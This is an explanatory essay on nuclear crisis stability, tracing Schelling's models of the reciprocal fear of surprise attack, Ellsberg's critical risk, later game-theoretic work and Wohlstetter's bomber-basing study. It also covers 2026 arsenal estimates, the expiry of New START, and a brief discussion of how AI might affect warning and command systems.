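# Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack and Crisis Stability: Nuclear Origins and the Effect of AI

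## Why the ability to strike back became the central problem

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack is a problem in the theory of war, especially nuclear strategy. Two states that both prefer peace can still come close to war if each suspects that the other may attack first and sees an advantage in acting before that happens. If a government has no wish to attack but its rival does not know this, the rival may strike out of fear, which gives the peaceful government a reason to strike sooner. The American economist Thomas Schelling modelled the problem in 1958. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes it as a worry about the enemy's "striking us to keep us from striking him to keep him from striking us".

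The strength of this fear depends largely on how well the victim of an attack could still strike back. A state that would lose all its nuclear weapons in the first hour of a war has good reason to use them early, and its enemy has good reason to attack. Both reasons weaken if most of the weapons would survive. Strategists use the term crisis stability for a situation in which neither side would gain enough from striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis.

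### First strikes, second strikes and the two gunfighters

A first strike is a nuclear attack that a state launches before its enemy has launched anything, usually against the enemy's own nuclear forces. Counterforce is the targeting of weapons and command systems instead of cities. A disarming strike is a first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate effectively. A state has a second-strike capability if it could absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. Damage is unacceptable if the prospect of it would persuade the attacker's government that the attack was not worth making, so there is no fixed threshold.

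By the late 1950s, most people who followed the subject accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union could each virtually obliterate the other. Schelling argued that it still mattered who struck first, because an attacker would aim at the other side's retaliatory weapons. If it could expect to destroy enough of them, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it.

He explained the point with the gunfighters of television westerns. Either man can kill the other with a revolver, but the one who draws first may survive. Each therefore has a reason to shoot and knows that the other does too, and the survivor can say that he killed in self-defence. If either man, once shot, would live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, drawing first would gain nothing, even though the guns were just as deadly. Neither man would then have much reason to suspect the other of trying it.

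Safety therefore requires that each side be able to destroy the other even after the other has struck first, so weapons should be counted by how many would survive an attack. In Schelling's example, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival. Schelling called a weapon that can hurt only people, and cannot damage the other side's striking force, "profoundly defensive", because it gives its owner no incentive to strike first. A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles does create that incentive, even though it may sound more humane.

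A gunfighter who is still standing needs only to pull the trigger, but a state whose missiles survive an attack cannot launch them without working nuclear command and control. This consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications through which the state detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends launch orders.

States might strike first for different reasons. A government attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to attack, and preventively when it expects the enemy to be stronger later, even if no enemy attack is imminent. An attack may also come without a preceding crisis. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's ideas, uses the strategists' phrase "bolt from the blue" for an attack without warning. Reciprocal fear bears most directly on preemption, which depends on what one side believes the other is about to do. A second-strike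 capability discourages all these attacks, since the victim can retaliate whatever the attacker's motive was. But a bolt from the blue is the hardest test of the victim's forces, because it would catch aircraft on the ground, some submarines in port and leaders unprepared to decide.

### Bombers, Sputnik and the search for safeguards

In the early 1950s the United States relied for retaliation mainly on Strategic Air Command bombers, which were parked at airfields whose locations the Soviet Union knew. Schelling observed that an aiming error of two or three miles might make little difference when a multi-megaton bomb was used against a large city, and that the same was unfortunately true for unsheltered planes. An attacker had to strike before the bombers took off, but did not need great accuracy.

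In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open their territory to each other's photographic aircraft, a plan called Open Skies. The Soviet leadership rejected it as espionage. Schelling thought the proposal unorthodox because most disarmament plans started from the premise that fewer and less powerful weapons would make war less likely or less violent. Open Skies was based on the idea that weapons are not provocative as long as their owner is clearly holding them in reserve. On this view, a state with no plan to attack should want its enemy to see that, because some secrets endanger the state that keeps them.

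Two events in the autumn of 1957 made the matter more urgent. On 4 October the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit with a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. Such a missile would reach the other superpower in about half an hour instead of the hours a bomber needed, leaving very little time to get aircraft off the ground. In November a panel of outside experts, the Gaither committee, reported to Eisenhower that the American bomber force was vulnerable to surprise attack and urged him to protect it.

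A year later, in November 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva for a conference on preventing surprise attack. The conference ended in December without agreement. The Western delegations wanted to study inspection and warning as technical questions, while the Soviet side tied them to wider disarmament measures in Europe.

The Geneva conference produced no safeguards, but according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling recalled both it and the Gaither report in a 2013 foreword describing how he had come to think about stable deterrence. In his 1960 book, he had already argued that measures against surprise attack aim first to protect weapons, especially those most destructive to people, because those are the weapons of retaliation. He doubted that such measures could be called a first step towards disarmament at all. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation,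 a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, argued in January 1959 that a state can secure its ability to retaliate only through continuing effort.

### Silos, submarines, aircraft and trucks

That effort has produced four main ways of basing nuclear weapons, and each protects them by different means.

A silo is an underground shaft of concrete and steel that holds one missile. It cannot move and an enemy can find it on satellite images, so it is built hard enough that an attacker has to land a warhead very close to destroy the missile. In 1960 Schelling expected that an attacker might have to fire several missiles to hit a hardened shelter directly enough. Better accuracy has since weakened that protection, and so have missiles that carry several warheads, each able to hit a different target (MIRVs). Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a survey for the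 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that one such missile could threaten the missiles in up to ten silos. Leaders may therefore feel pressure in a crisis to fire before they lose their weapons. Russia and the United States have for decades given the danger of losing their missiles as their reason for keeping them on high alert. High alert permits launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors indicate an attack, before enemy warheads land.

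A ballistic-missile submarine on patrol is hidden in the open ocean, so an attacker has no fixed point to aim at. The states that first built these submarines argued that they made for stability because they were relatively invulnerable to surprise attack. Schelling suggested that Americans should be glad of Soviet missile submarines too, since an enemy who trusts his own forces to survive has less reason to strike early. Kristensen and Korda place about 970 of the roughly 1,770 deployed US warheads on submarines. They also point out that a submarine close to another country's coast can hit targets there much faster than a land-based intercontinental missile can. A submarine that reassures its owner may therefore alarm that country.

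Aircraft depend on taking off before an attack arrives. In the 1950s the remedies were to disperse them over many bases, shelter them, and keep some constantly in the air. One advantage they have over missiles is that a government can send them up during a crisis and then call them back. Parked bombers are still vulnerable; in 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers on the ground. Kristensen and Korda put the Russian fleet at about 67 aircraft before that year and about 60 after it. The drones carried no nuclear weapons and the attack came in the middle of a long war, so the episode is only limited evidence about a nuclear first strike.

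Road-mobile launchers are heavy trucks that each carry a missile. They are much less resistant to blast than silos and survive by moving and hiding. An attacker therefore has to know where a truck will be when the warhead arrives, which may be half an hour after launch. Russia deploys its Yars missile both in silos and on mobile launchers, and China has a mobile version of its DF-41.

### Present arsenals and the end of New START

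Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, were on ballistic missiles on high alert. The table gives their estimates for the three largest arsenals. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The Chinese figure for intercontinental missiles is the sum of the types they list.

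| January 2026 | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Launchers for submarine-based missiles | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |

China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia but far fewer warheads, most of which it probably keeps in storage. More than 300 of its launchers are silos for a single type of missile. The US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China had loaded over 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. It is not publicly known whether any of these missiles carry nuclear warheads.

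Until this year, the New START treaty limited American and Russian nuclear forces. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). (The estimates in the table exceed 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead and left out shorter-range weapons.) In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the treaty nevertheless expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response, leaving no legally binding limits on the two countries'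 strategic deployments. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, but Beijing has resisted, citing its much smaller arsenal.

The treaty's expiry affects the fear of a first strike in at least two ways. Each side now knows less about the other because the treaty's declarations have ended. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 with the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine then kept them from resuming normally. Each side is also free to load more warheads onto its existing missiles. American land-based missiles currently carry one warhead each, and half of them could carry up to three. Kristensen and Korda think the Trump administration may increase the number of warheads on its strategic missiles. If it added warheads to the missiles in silos, those silos would become more valuable targets.

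### The questions in dispute

All of this assumes that fear of a first strike is a real cause of war, which is open to challenge. Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote in the early 1960s that "a main determinant of the likelihood of war" was the nature of military technology and expectations at the time. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* argues that the early strategists often misread history and drew a simplified lesson about surprise attacks and arms races from the two world wars. If this criticism is right, governments go to war over political aims, and the vulnerability of their missiles matters less than Schelling supposed.

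The second dispute concerns artificial intelligence (AI). AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers, or disable the systems that transmit launch orders. It might make warning more reliable, or hurry leaders into acting on a false alarm. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI might even consider a preventive attack justified. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, with the working assumption that it is used mainly for support tasks such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and not for targeting or launch authority. All nine nuclear-armed states keep these systems highly secret, so outsiders have little means of checking this assumption.

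## Schelling: how fear of attack can make both sides attack

Schelling's 1958 RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which became chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think that the burglar thinks so, and each further step in this reasoning seems to give both men another reason to fire first. Schelling asked whether a temptation too weak to cause an attack by itself could grow, through such reasoning, until two rational players attacked each other. He noted that business partners face the same problem if each suspects the other of planning to run off with the joint funds.

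Schelling first tried to model the fear of attack with a list of probabilities. P₁ was the chance that the other side really prefers to attack, P₂ the chance that it thinks I do, P₃ the chance that it thinks I think it does, and so on. The overall chance of attack would then be 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…, which grows with every term. He dropped this formula because it didn't generate the later terms. Each was a separate guess, and a player could add as many as he liked. Schelling needed a model in which each side's expectations depended on the other's.

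### The payoff game

Schelling instead built a game in which two players decide at the same moment whether to attack or wait. Peace is worth 1 to each player and simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth h, the first-strike payoff, and suffering one is worth −h. In his main example, h is 0.5. The table gives the payoffs to one side.

| | Enemy waits | Enemy attacks |
|---|---|---|
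| **Wait** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Attack** | 0.5 | 0 |

Neither side has an aggressive motive, since even a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace. But a player who is sure that the enemy will attack does better by attacking too, which yields 0, than by waiting, which yields −0.5. Both players will therefore wait if each expects the other to wait, and both will attack if each expects an attack. Schelling assumed that two players who can see that mutual waiting is best for both will choose it. He admitted that this was questionable if peace was only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, because someone might then attack just to be safe.

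Schelling then added a reason for fear. Each player has some probability P of attacking even though he should not. He may be irrational, he may value a surprise attack more than the table suggests, or someone may launch the bombers by mistake. Both players know both probabilities.

Whether a player should attack or wait depends on P and h. If the enemy stays at peace, which has probability 1 − P, attacking loses 1 − h, the difference between peace and a successful surprise. If the enemy attacks, which has probability P, attacking at the same time saves h. Attacking is therefore better when P × h > (1 − P) × (1 − h), which simplifies to P > 1 − h. If h is 0.5, a player should wait as long as the enemy's probability of irrational attack is below 0.5. His own probability of irrational attack does not affect the choice, because it matters only in cases where he attacks whatever he has chosen.

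Suppose that P is 0.2 for each side. If both choose to wait, the chance that nobody attacks is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Each side is as likely to surprise the other as to be surprised, so those two payoffs cancel and waiting is worth 0.64. Attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so both wait. If P is 0.8 for each side, waiting is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1. Each side now prefers to attack and knows that the other does too, so they attack simultaneously and both end with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off, with 0.04 each, under a binding agreement to wait.

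Surprisingly, fear in this game either leaves the risk unchanged or makes both sides attack. If each side has a 40 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, worry about the other's worry does not raise the risk, because both see that 40 is below the threshold and choose to wait. At 51 per cent both attack for certain. In Schelling's words, "it is either joint attack or no attack". The two risks do not add up, and one unreliable player is enough to cause a joint attack. If one side's probability is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2, the reliable side attacks in self-defence. The unreliable side would have preferred that both wait, for an expected payoff of 0.46 rather than 0.4, but it foresees the other's attack and so attacks as well.

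Layers of suspicion therefore don't add to the danger when both players know the basic risks. If neither risk is large enough to justify a shot, both men on the stairs can work that out and have nothing further to fear. Schelling checked this with a version of the game in which the players take turns, with each turn representing another round of "he thinks I think". Extra turns made no difference unless each one brought a new chance of an irrational attack. If those chances added up to more than the threshold, whoever moved first attacked at once.

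Schelling added in a footnote that a state may also benefit from losing some of its own capacity for surprise. Let the two probabilities be 0.2 and 0.6. The more reliable side attacks, because 0.6 is above the threshold, and both end with 0. If that side plainly could not achieve surprise, it would gain nothing by attacking, so both would wait and do better than 0. A state might therefore even pay to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their joint vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they cannot do business.

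### How vulnerable forces lower the threshold

The first-strike payoff is simply given in this game, but in practice it depends on what weapons each side has and where it keeps them. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, made that connection in a talk to the American Economic Association. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, compared a government's values for three outcomes: no nuclear war, striking first and being struck first. He called the probability of enemy attack at which the government would be indifferent between striking and waiting the "critical risk". The formula is

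critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) ÷ (value of no war − value of being struck first).

With Schelling's payoffs this gives 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. Schelling's own threshold is higher, at one half, because he allowed for both sides attacking at once, in which case neither achieves surprise and both get 0. Ellsberg's formula assumes that a state that strikes always gets the full benefit of going first. A government that is confident of striking first will therefore attack on weaker suspicion.

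By the same formula, the critical risk rises when the enemy's weapons are better protected. Suppose that the enemy's forces became so hard to destroy that striking first was worth −0.4 on the same scale, only slightly better than being struck at −0.5. The critical risk would rise to 1.4 ÷ 1.5, or about 93 per cent. If the two values were equal, it would reach 100 per cent, and the government would have no reason to strike first even if it were certain that an attack was coming. Ellsberg therefore favoured missile submarines, bombers kept in the air, and hardened or mobile missiles, which reduced what the Soviet Union could gain by striking first without adding much to what the United States could gain by doing so.

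His example of a bad choice was a plan to put medium-range American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites from which they could not be launched quickly. Supporters expected the missiles to strengthen deterrence. Ellsberg replied that they would hardly reduce the value of a Soviet first strike, because a surprise attack could destroy most of them, but would greatly increase the value of an American one. Soviet leaders would have more to lose by waiting, which would lower their critical risk, and more reason to expect an American attack. The risk they perceived would therefore be closer to the risk they would tolerate.

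Ellsberg thought that the interaction Schelling had described mattered most when both sides' critical risks were low. The problem is much smaller when both sides have forces that would survive an attack, because only near-certainty of being attacked would then justify striking first. But the calculation relies on American guesses about Soviet values. Ellsberg warned that these guesses could be wrong, that the values could change quickly, and that Soviet behaviour might be impulsive or poorly coordinated. He therefore wanted a wide margin for error, and called his framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

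### Nervousness and false alarms

Neither calculation explains the gradual build-up of fear on the stairs. Schelling found that he could reproduce it by dropping the assumption that the players choose whether to shoot. Suppose that the householder shoots out of nervousness, and that he gets more nervous the more likely he thinks the burglar is to shoot. The burglar reacts in the same way. Each man's fear then increases the other's, and a shot becomes more and more likely.

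This theory relies on the players being nervous, and Schelling wanted one that also applied to rational players. He suggested that a committee could behave in roughly this way. If its members have different thresholds for supporting an attack and attendance varies from day to day, a majority for attack becomes more likely as the danger seems to grow. But the version he worked out in detail concerned warning systems.

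Surprise attack was in the news while Schelling was developing his model. He worked on it in London between February and April 1958, according to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of the model. By October 1957, the Strategic Air Command had begun to keep up to a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes. In April 1958, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cited a press report that American bombers had several times set out after radar operators mistook meteorites and other objects for an attack. He asked his audience to imagine Soviet bombers taking off in response to a similar mistake. The two fleets would meet over the Arctic, and each side would conclude that the other had started a war.

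Schelling's second model treats this worry as a choice about how sensitive to make a warning system. Let R be the probability that the system detects a real attack, and let B be the probability that a false alarm leads its owner to attack by mistake. A cautious operator may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, and a jumpy one may do the reverse. More money can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, catching more real attacks means acting on weaker evidence, so B rises with R. If A is the probability of an irrational attack from any other cause, the total probability that this side attacks is P = A + B − AB.

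Detection also changes what a surprise attack is worth. The attack succeeds only if the victim's warning fails, so its expected value falls from h to (1 − R)h. Each government then picks the sensitivity that suits it best, given what it sees the enemy doing. Writing Pₑ for the enemy's probability of attack and Rₑ for the reliability of the enemy's warning, the best setting is the one at which

extra B per unit of extra R = Pₑh(1 − B) ÷ {(1 − Pₑ)[1 − h(1 − Rₑ)] − Pₑh(1 − R)}.

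The numerator measures the benefit of catching a few more real attacks, and the denominator measures what the government loses each time it attacks by mistake instead of waiting. As the enemy becomes more likely to attack, the numerator grows and the denominator shrinks, so the government accepts more false alarms.

The enemy sees this, finds itself in greater danger and makes its own system more sensitive, and the first government responds in turn. In Schelling's model, this process settles down only if the two sides' rates of response multiply to less than 1. If each side raises its probability of mistaken attack by half a point for every point on the other side, an initial increase of one point grows to about 1.33 points and stops. If each raises it by more than a point, the risk keeps growing until the model's assumptions no longer hold or both sides prefer to attack outright.

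This is the multiplier that the payoff game lacked. Both governments are rational. Each repeatedly decides how much evidence to require before concluding that a war has begun, but neither ever decides to start one. The model also accounts for human doubt, because B includes only the false alarms on which a government acts. An officer who distrusts the warning on his screen lowers B, which in turn lowers R.

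The model simplifies how governments think by assuming that each side reacts to the other's present setting without foreseeing the other's reply. Schelling found, however, that the same settings could result if neither side could observe the other's choice and each had to infer it from the available technology. He also noticed that the spiral can weaken because an alert enemy is hard to surprise. A mistaken attack on such an enemy turns out worse, so a government may become more careful about false alarms as its enemy becomes more sensitive.

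### Why a deal on alerts would help, and why it is hard to check

When both sides are alike, the expected value to each is (1 − P)², because the chances of inflicting and suffering a surprise cancel out. This value is highest when B is zero. Suppose each side has a 1 per cent chance of attacking for reasons unrelated to warning, and false alarms add another 4 per cent. The value to each is then about 0.90, compared with about 0.98 if neither had a warning system. Each government has a good reason for its own setting, which protects it against surprise, but it ignores the danger its false alarms create for the other side, much as factories that pollute each other's water ignore the harm they do to one another.

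Abolishing warning is the best agreement only under restrictive conditions. If a successful surprise were worth more than peace, so that h was above 1, only some chance of detection would keep each side from attacking deliberately. If one side is more likely to attack irrationally, the other may also want to keep some warning against it. A third armed state makes both sides less willing to reduce their warning. Schelling compared them to two watchmen patrolling the same dark building, who would be safer from each other if both were slower to shoot but may also have to face a burglar.

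Even a bargain that suited both sides would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count radars, but they cannot observe how long a commander would wait to be sure or what risks a president would accept, because nobody has made those decisions yet. Cheating might be discovered only if it led to war, when it would be too late for any penalty to matter. Schelling added that a treaty on the subject would require governments to admit that they have some chance of attacking irrationally, which they may find politically difficult.

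He thought that the two sides might have to work on the equipment instead. They could agree to spend more on warning systems, so that each side detected more real attacks for the same number of false alarms, and the richer side might pay for some of the other's improvements. They could also design forces that were poorly suited to surprise attack. But better equipment would not always be safer, because some improvements would lead both governments to choose settings that produced more false alarms than before. The same could happen with AI in warning systems.

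### Where the word "stability" came from

The 1958 paper uses "stability" as it is used in mechanics, where an equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. A round-bottomed dish is stable in this sense because it rocks when pushed and then settles back. A pencil balanced on its end is also in equilibrium, but the slightest push knocks it over. Schelling asked whether the two governments' alert levels were more like the dish or the pencil.

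Wilson argues that Schelling took this way of thinking from economics and owed little of it to game theory. Schelling trained in the 1940s as a follower of John Maynard Keynes, the English economist who explained how spending drives a country's income. In Keynes's theory, an increase in investment raises national income by more than the increase itself, an effect known as the multiplier. In his early work, Schelling built models of this kind. He tested them by drawing two curves and checking which one crossed the other from below, and he called a model without a finite multiplier "explosive". His paper on surprise attack uses the same test and the same words, "multiplier" and "explosive".

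Schelling never acknowledged the connection, either in print or in his correspondence with Wilson before his death in 2016. The case therefore depends on the resemblance between the two sets of models, which is close even in the algebra. The resemblance also explains why Schelling moved on from the payoff game after it failed to give him a multiplier.

Wilson also claims that stability originally had nothing to do with second-strike capability. The 1958 paper does not discuss protecting weapons for retaliation. Schelling began a year at RAND late that summer, and in September Albert Wohlstetter was revising an essay on protecting weapons for that purpose. Wohlstetter wrote "The balance is unstable" on his draft, crossed out the last word, and wrote that devising a stable equilibrium took great ingenuity and realism. By December Schelling too was arguing that stability depended on second-strike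 capability. In Wilson's view, the strategists had attached an attractive technical term to policies they already favoured.

The two ideas fit together better than Wilson's account suggests, though that account may well be right as history. Weapons that survive an attack reduce h. In the payoff game, a lower h raises the threshold 1 − h, so attack becomes worthwhile only when the risk is greater. In the warning model, a lower h makes surprise less damaging to the victim, so governments can demand better evidence. These conclusions follow from Schelling's equations, although he did not draw them in the spring of 1958.

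### When each side is unsure what the other wants

Both of Schelling's models assume that each side knows how likely the other is to attack irrationally, which governments in a crisis rarely know. Later economists dropped this assumption and found that uncertainty about the other side's motives can also multiply fear, even without nervousness or faulty radar.

An invented example shows how. It keeps Schelling's payoffs for war, but each government places its own secret value v on peace. If p is the chance that the other side strikes, striking is worth 0.5(1 − p) and waiting is worth v(1 − p) − 0.5p. A government therefore strikes if v is below 0.5 ÷ (1 − p). Without fear of attack (p = 0), only governments that value peace at less than 0.5 would strike. Once others know that such governments exist, some that value peace slightly more will strike as a precaution, which gives still others a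 reason to do the same.

How far this goes depends on how many governments are close to indifferent. In one case the possible values of v are spread evenly from 0.45 to 2.45, and in the other from 0.45 to 0.95. The table shows how the chance that a government strikes changes as each side takes account of the other's fear.

| Round of reasoning | v between 0.45 and 2.45 | v between 0.45 and 0.95 |
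|---|---|---|
| No fear of the other side | 2.5% | 10% |
| First | 3.1% | 21% |
| Second | 3.3% | 37% |
| Third | 3.4% | 68% |
| Fourth | 3.4% | 100% |

In the wide spread, each extra point of fear adds only about a quarter of a point to the chance of a strike, so the process dies out. In the narrow spread, it adds more than a point each time, and fear grows until both sides are certain of a strike, even though nine in ten of the governments would never have attacked a neighbour they trusted. The same would happen in the wide spread if both sides somehow came to believe that the chance of a strike was above about 74 per cent.

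Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved a general result of this kind for two states deciding whether to acquire new weapons. Each state knows its own cost of arming, c, but not the other's. A state that is unarmed against an armed rival loses d, which is more than arming ever costs. A few aggressive types of government have such low costs that they would arm whatever the rival did. Let F(c) be the share of types with costs up to c. If F(c) × d is at least as large as c at every level of cost, the only equilibrium is one in which every type arms, however rare the aggressive types are. Costs distributed evenly over the possible range meet this condition. Arming does not spread to every type if low-cost types are scarce enough, because a moderately peaceful state then has little reason to expect to meet one. It also cannot start to spread if one side's preferences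 are public knowledge.

Talk can help here, even though neither side has to tell the truth. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which most governments, including the most aggressive, send a conciliatory message, while moderately tough governments send a hostile one. Two hostile messages reassure both sides, since they show that neither is among the most aggressive. If aggressive types are rare, most pairs exchange friendly messages and then do not arm, and the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero. Baliga and Sjöström note that this remedy would not work for Schelling's false alarms, because a promise cannot correct a radar error, or for decisions to attack when governments see a large advantage in going first. Their account of how fear spreads is therefore more relevant to a nuclear crisis between vulnerable forces than their remedy is.

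In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) separate two motives for attack. The predatory motive is what a state gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour, and the preemptive motive is the loss it avoids by attacking rather than waiting when its neighbour attacks. When both sides know all the payoffs, peace can last as long as the predatory motive is absent. If each side instead has a slightly different estimate of the value of peace, peace also requires that a state lose more by attacking a peaceful neighbour than it would avoid losing through preemption. This remains true even if the estimates become almost perfectly accurate.

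In the payoff game, their condition is that 1 − h must be greater than h, so h must be below 0.5. In Schelling's own example, h is exactly 0.5. He assumed that two players who both prefer peace will trust each other to choose it, but a tiny amount of doubt is enough to undermine this assumption when a surprise attack is worth more than half as much as peace. His game therefore understates the danger where first-strike advantages are large.

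The same distinction explains why extra weapons can make war either more or less likely. They make war worse for the attacker, which weakens the predatory motive, but also worse for the victim of a surprise attack, which may strengthen the preemptive motive. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that very destructive weapons such as nuclear bombs will usually deter war, while semi-automatic rifles in the hands of rival militias may make it more likely. Unequal strength can even reduce the risk of war, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side has little to gain from a surprise attack, provided that the weaker side can still inflict serious losses on an attacker.

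But mutual fear escalates only in some conflicts. According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), a later game-theoretic study, one side's aggressiveness encourages the other's if conflict would do fairly little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a state that expects its rival to be aggressive becomes more cautious. Because nuclear war would be so destructive, this escalation is a serious possibility mainly where leaders believe that a first strike would spare them most of the harm.

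### Backing down, and the attack that never came

In all these models a frightened government can only attack or wait, though in a real crisis it can usually also back down. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied crises in which a state has this third option. He accepted the usual reasoning that when war seems likely enough and going first has an advantage, a preemptive strike may look like the least of evils, even if terrible retaliation would follow. But he found games that remain completely stable despite such an advantage, and set out four general conditions that together ensure this stability. A first-strike advantage is therefore only one of several factors that determine whether a crisis is stable.

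The payoff game shows why a third option matters. When each side had a 0.8 chance of attacking, striking was worth 0.1 and waiting 0.04. Suppose a government could instead concede the dispute, which would be worth 0.3 to it and leave its rival with no further reason to attack. It would concede, and a rival that knew it had this option would have less reason to expect a desperate attack.

Powell's point is strong against any argument that vulnerable missiles lead directly to war, but weaker against the dangers that interested Schelling most. Conceding a dispute over Berlin would not stop a radar operator from mistaking a flock of birds for bombers. Backing down may also look unsafe to a leader who believes that the other side's missiles are already being fuelled, or that one concession will bring another demand. It works best early in a crisis, while each government still has time to notice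 that the other has backed down.

The economic historian Alexander Field raises a more basic doubt in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (2014). He argues that game theory cannot explain why the Cold War passed without a nuclear strike, because it predicts one. He holds that the confrontation is a prisoner's dilemma if the players are rational and self-interested and an attack has some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or its will to retaliate. Attacking is then the best choice whatever the other side does. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, drew this conclusion and favoured attacking the Soviet Union at once. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower seriously considered preventive war, but neither would approve an unprovoked surprise attack. Many people also cooperate in laboratory versions of the prisoner's dilemma, contrary to the theory.

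Field's premise is stronger than he acknowledges. A chance of destroying enemy weapons makes attack the best choice against a peaceful enemy only if the expected result of attacking is better than peace, which means an h above 1 on Schelling's scale. If h is below 1, two selfish and rational players can both wait, and the theory does not predict war. Von Neumann's advice rested on a judgement about payoffs that Schelling did not share. If Wilson is right about its origin, Schelling's concept of stability did not come from game theory.

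Field has a better case when he says that deterrence depends on behaviour that strict self-interest does not justify. Once a country's cities are in ruins, it gains nothing by destroying the enemy's cities, so a purely selfish government might not retaliate. The low value Schelling gave to a first strike depends on the victim retaliating anyway, whether out of anger, duty or standing orders. His model assumes this retaliation without explaining it.

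The absence of a nuclear attack cannot settle the matter by itself. First strikes may never have promised enough to be tempting, leaders may have been tempted but held back on moral grounds, or the risk may have been real and both sides lucky.

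## Wohlstetter: retaliation has to be secured by continuing effort

Schelling's models take the value of a first strike as given. From 1951, Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND worked out what such a strike could do to actual bombers on their airfields. His best-known essay, *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), came out as a RAND paper in November 1958 and in a shorter version in *Foreign Affairs* two months later. It argues that a state deters attack by being able to use its nuclear weapons after being attacked, not by merely owning them, and that it has to keep working to maintain this ability as its enemy's forces change.

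### The air-base study

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to put its bombers. The Air Force's plan for 1956 to 1961 kept about 1,600 medium bombers of the B-47 family at some 30 bases in the United States in peacetime. Once war began, nearly all of them would fly to a network of about 70 bases overseas, because a B-47 could attack targets only about 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling, and the Soviet industrial heartland was at least 3,300 miles from the nearest U.S. base.

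Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, found that this plan left the bombers badly exposed. They estimated that a single Soviet attack with 120 atomic bombs could knock out 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers while they were still in the United States. With enough warning, crews could fly most of the aircraft away and losses would fall below 20 per cent, but many bases were too near the edge of the radar network to get that warning. The danger was greater overseas, where five-sixths of the planned operating bases were within 100 miles of the sea. Radar coverage over the sea was poor and submarines could launch weapons from it, so the bombers would rarely have time to escape.

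The Air Force could instead keep the bombers at home and refuel them in the air. But tankers were so expensive that a campaign against Soviet industry would cost more than three times as much as it would if the bombers landed overseas for fuel. Wohlstetter and his colleagues therefore recommended home bases combined with brief refuelling stops abroad. Bombers would spend only two or three hours on the ground at the airfields nearest to Soviet territory. The Air Force would keep more of these airfields than the bombers needed, so that Soviet planners would find it hard to guess which ones were in use.

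The study compared costs per surviving bomber as well as per bomber bought. Better defences at the overseas operating bases would add 30 per cent to the cost of each bomber bought, but reduce the cost of each bomber left after an attack by 35 per cent. The team still preferred refuelling stops, because defended bases would survive only a fairly small attack. The Soviet Union could also offset any additional bases by building more bombs.

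According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a sympathetic edition of Wohlstetter's writings, many officers resisted these findings at first. But by late 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main one and begun planning to keep its primary bases in the United States. The 1954 report's less dramatic account attributes changes in the original plan to the growing Soviet stockpile of nuclear weapons, and notes that some bomber units had already adopted refuelling bases. The study probably hastened a change that other pressures also favoured.

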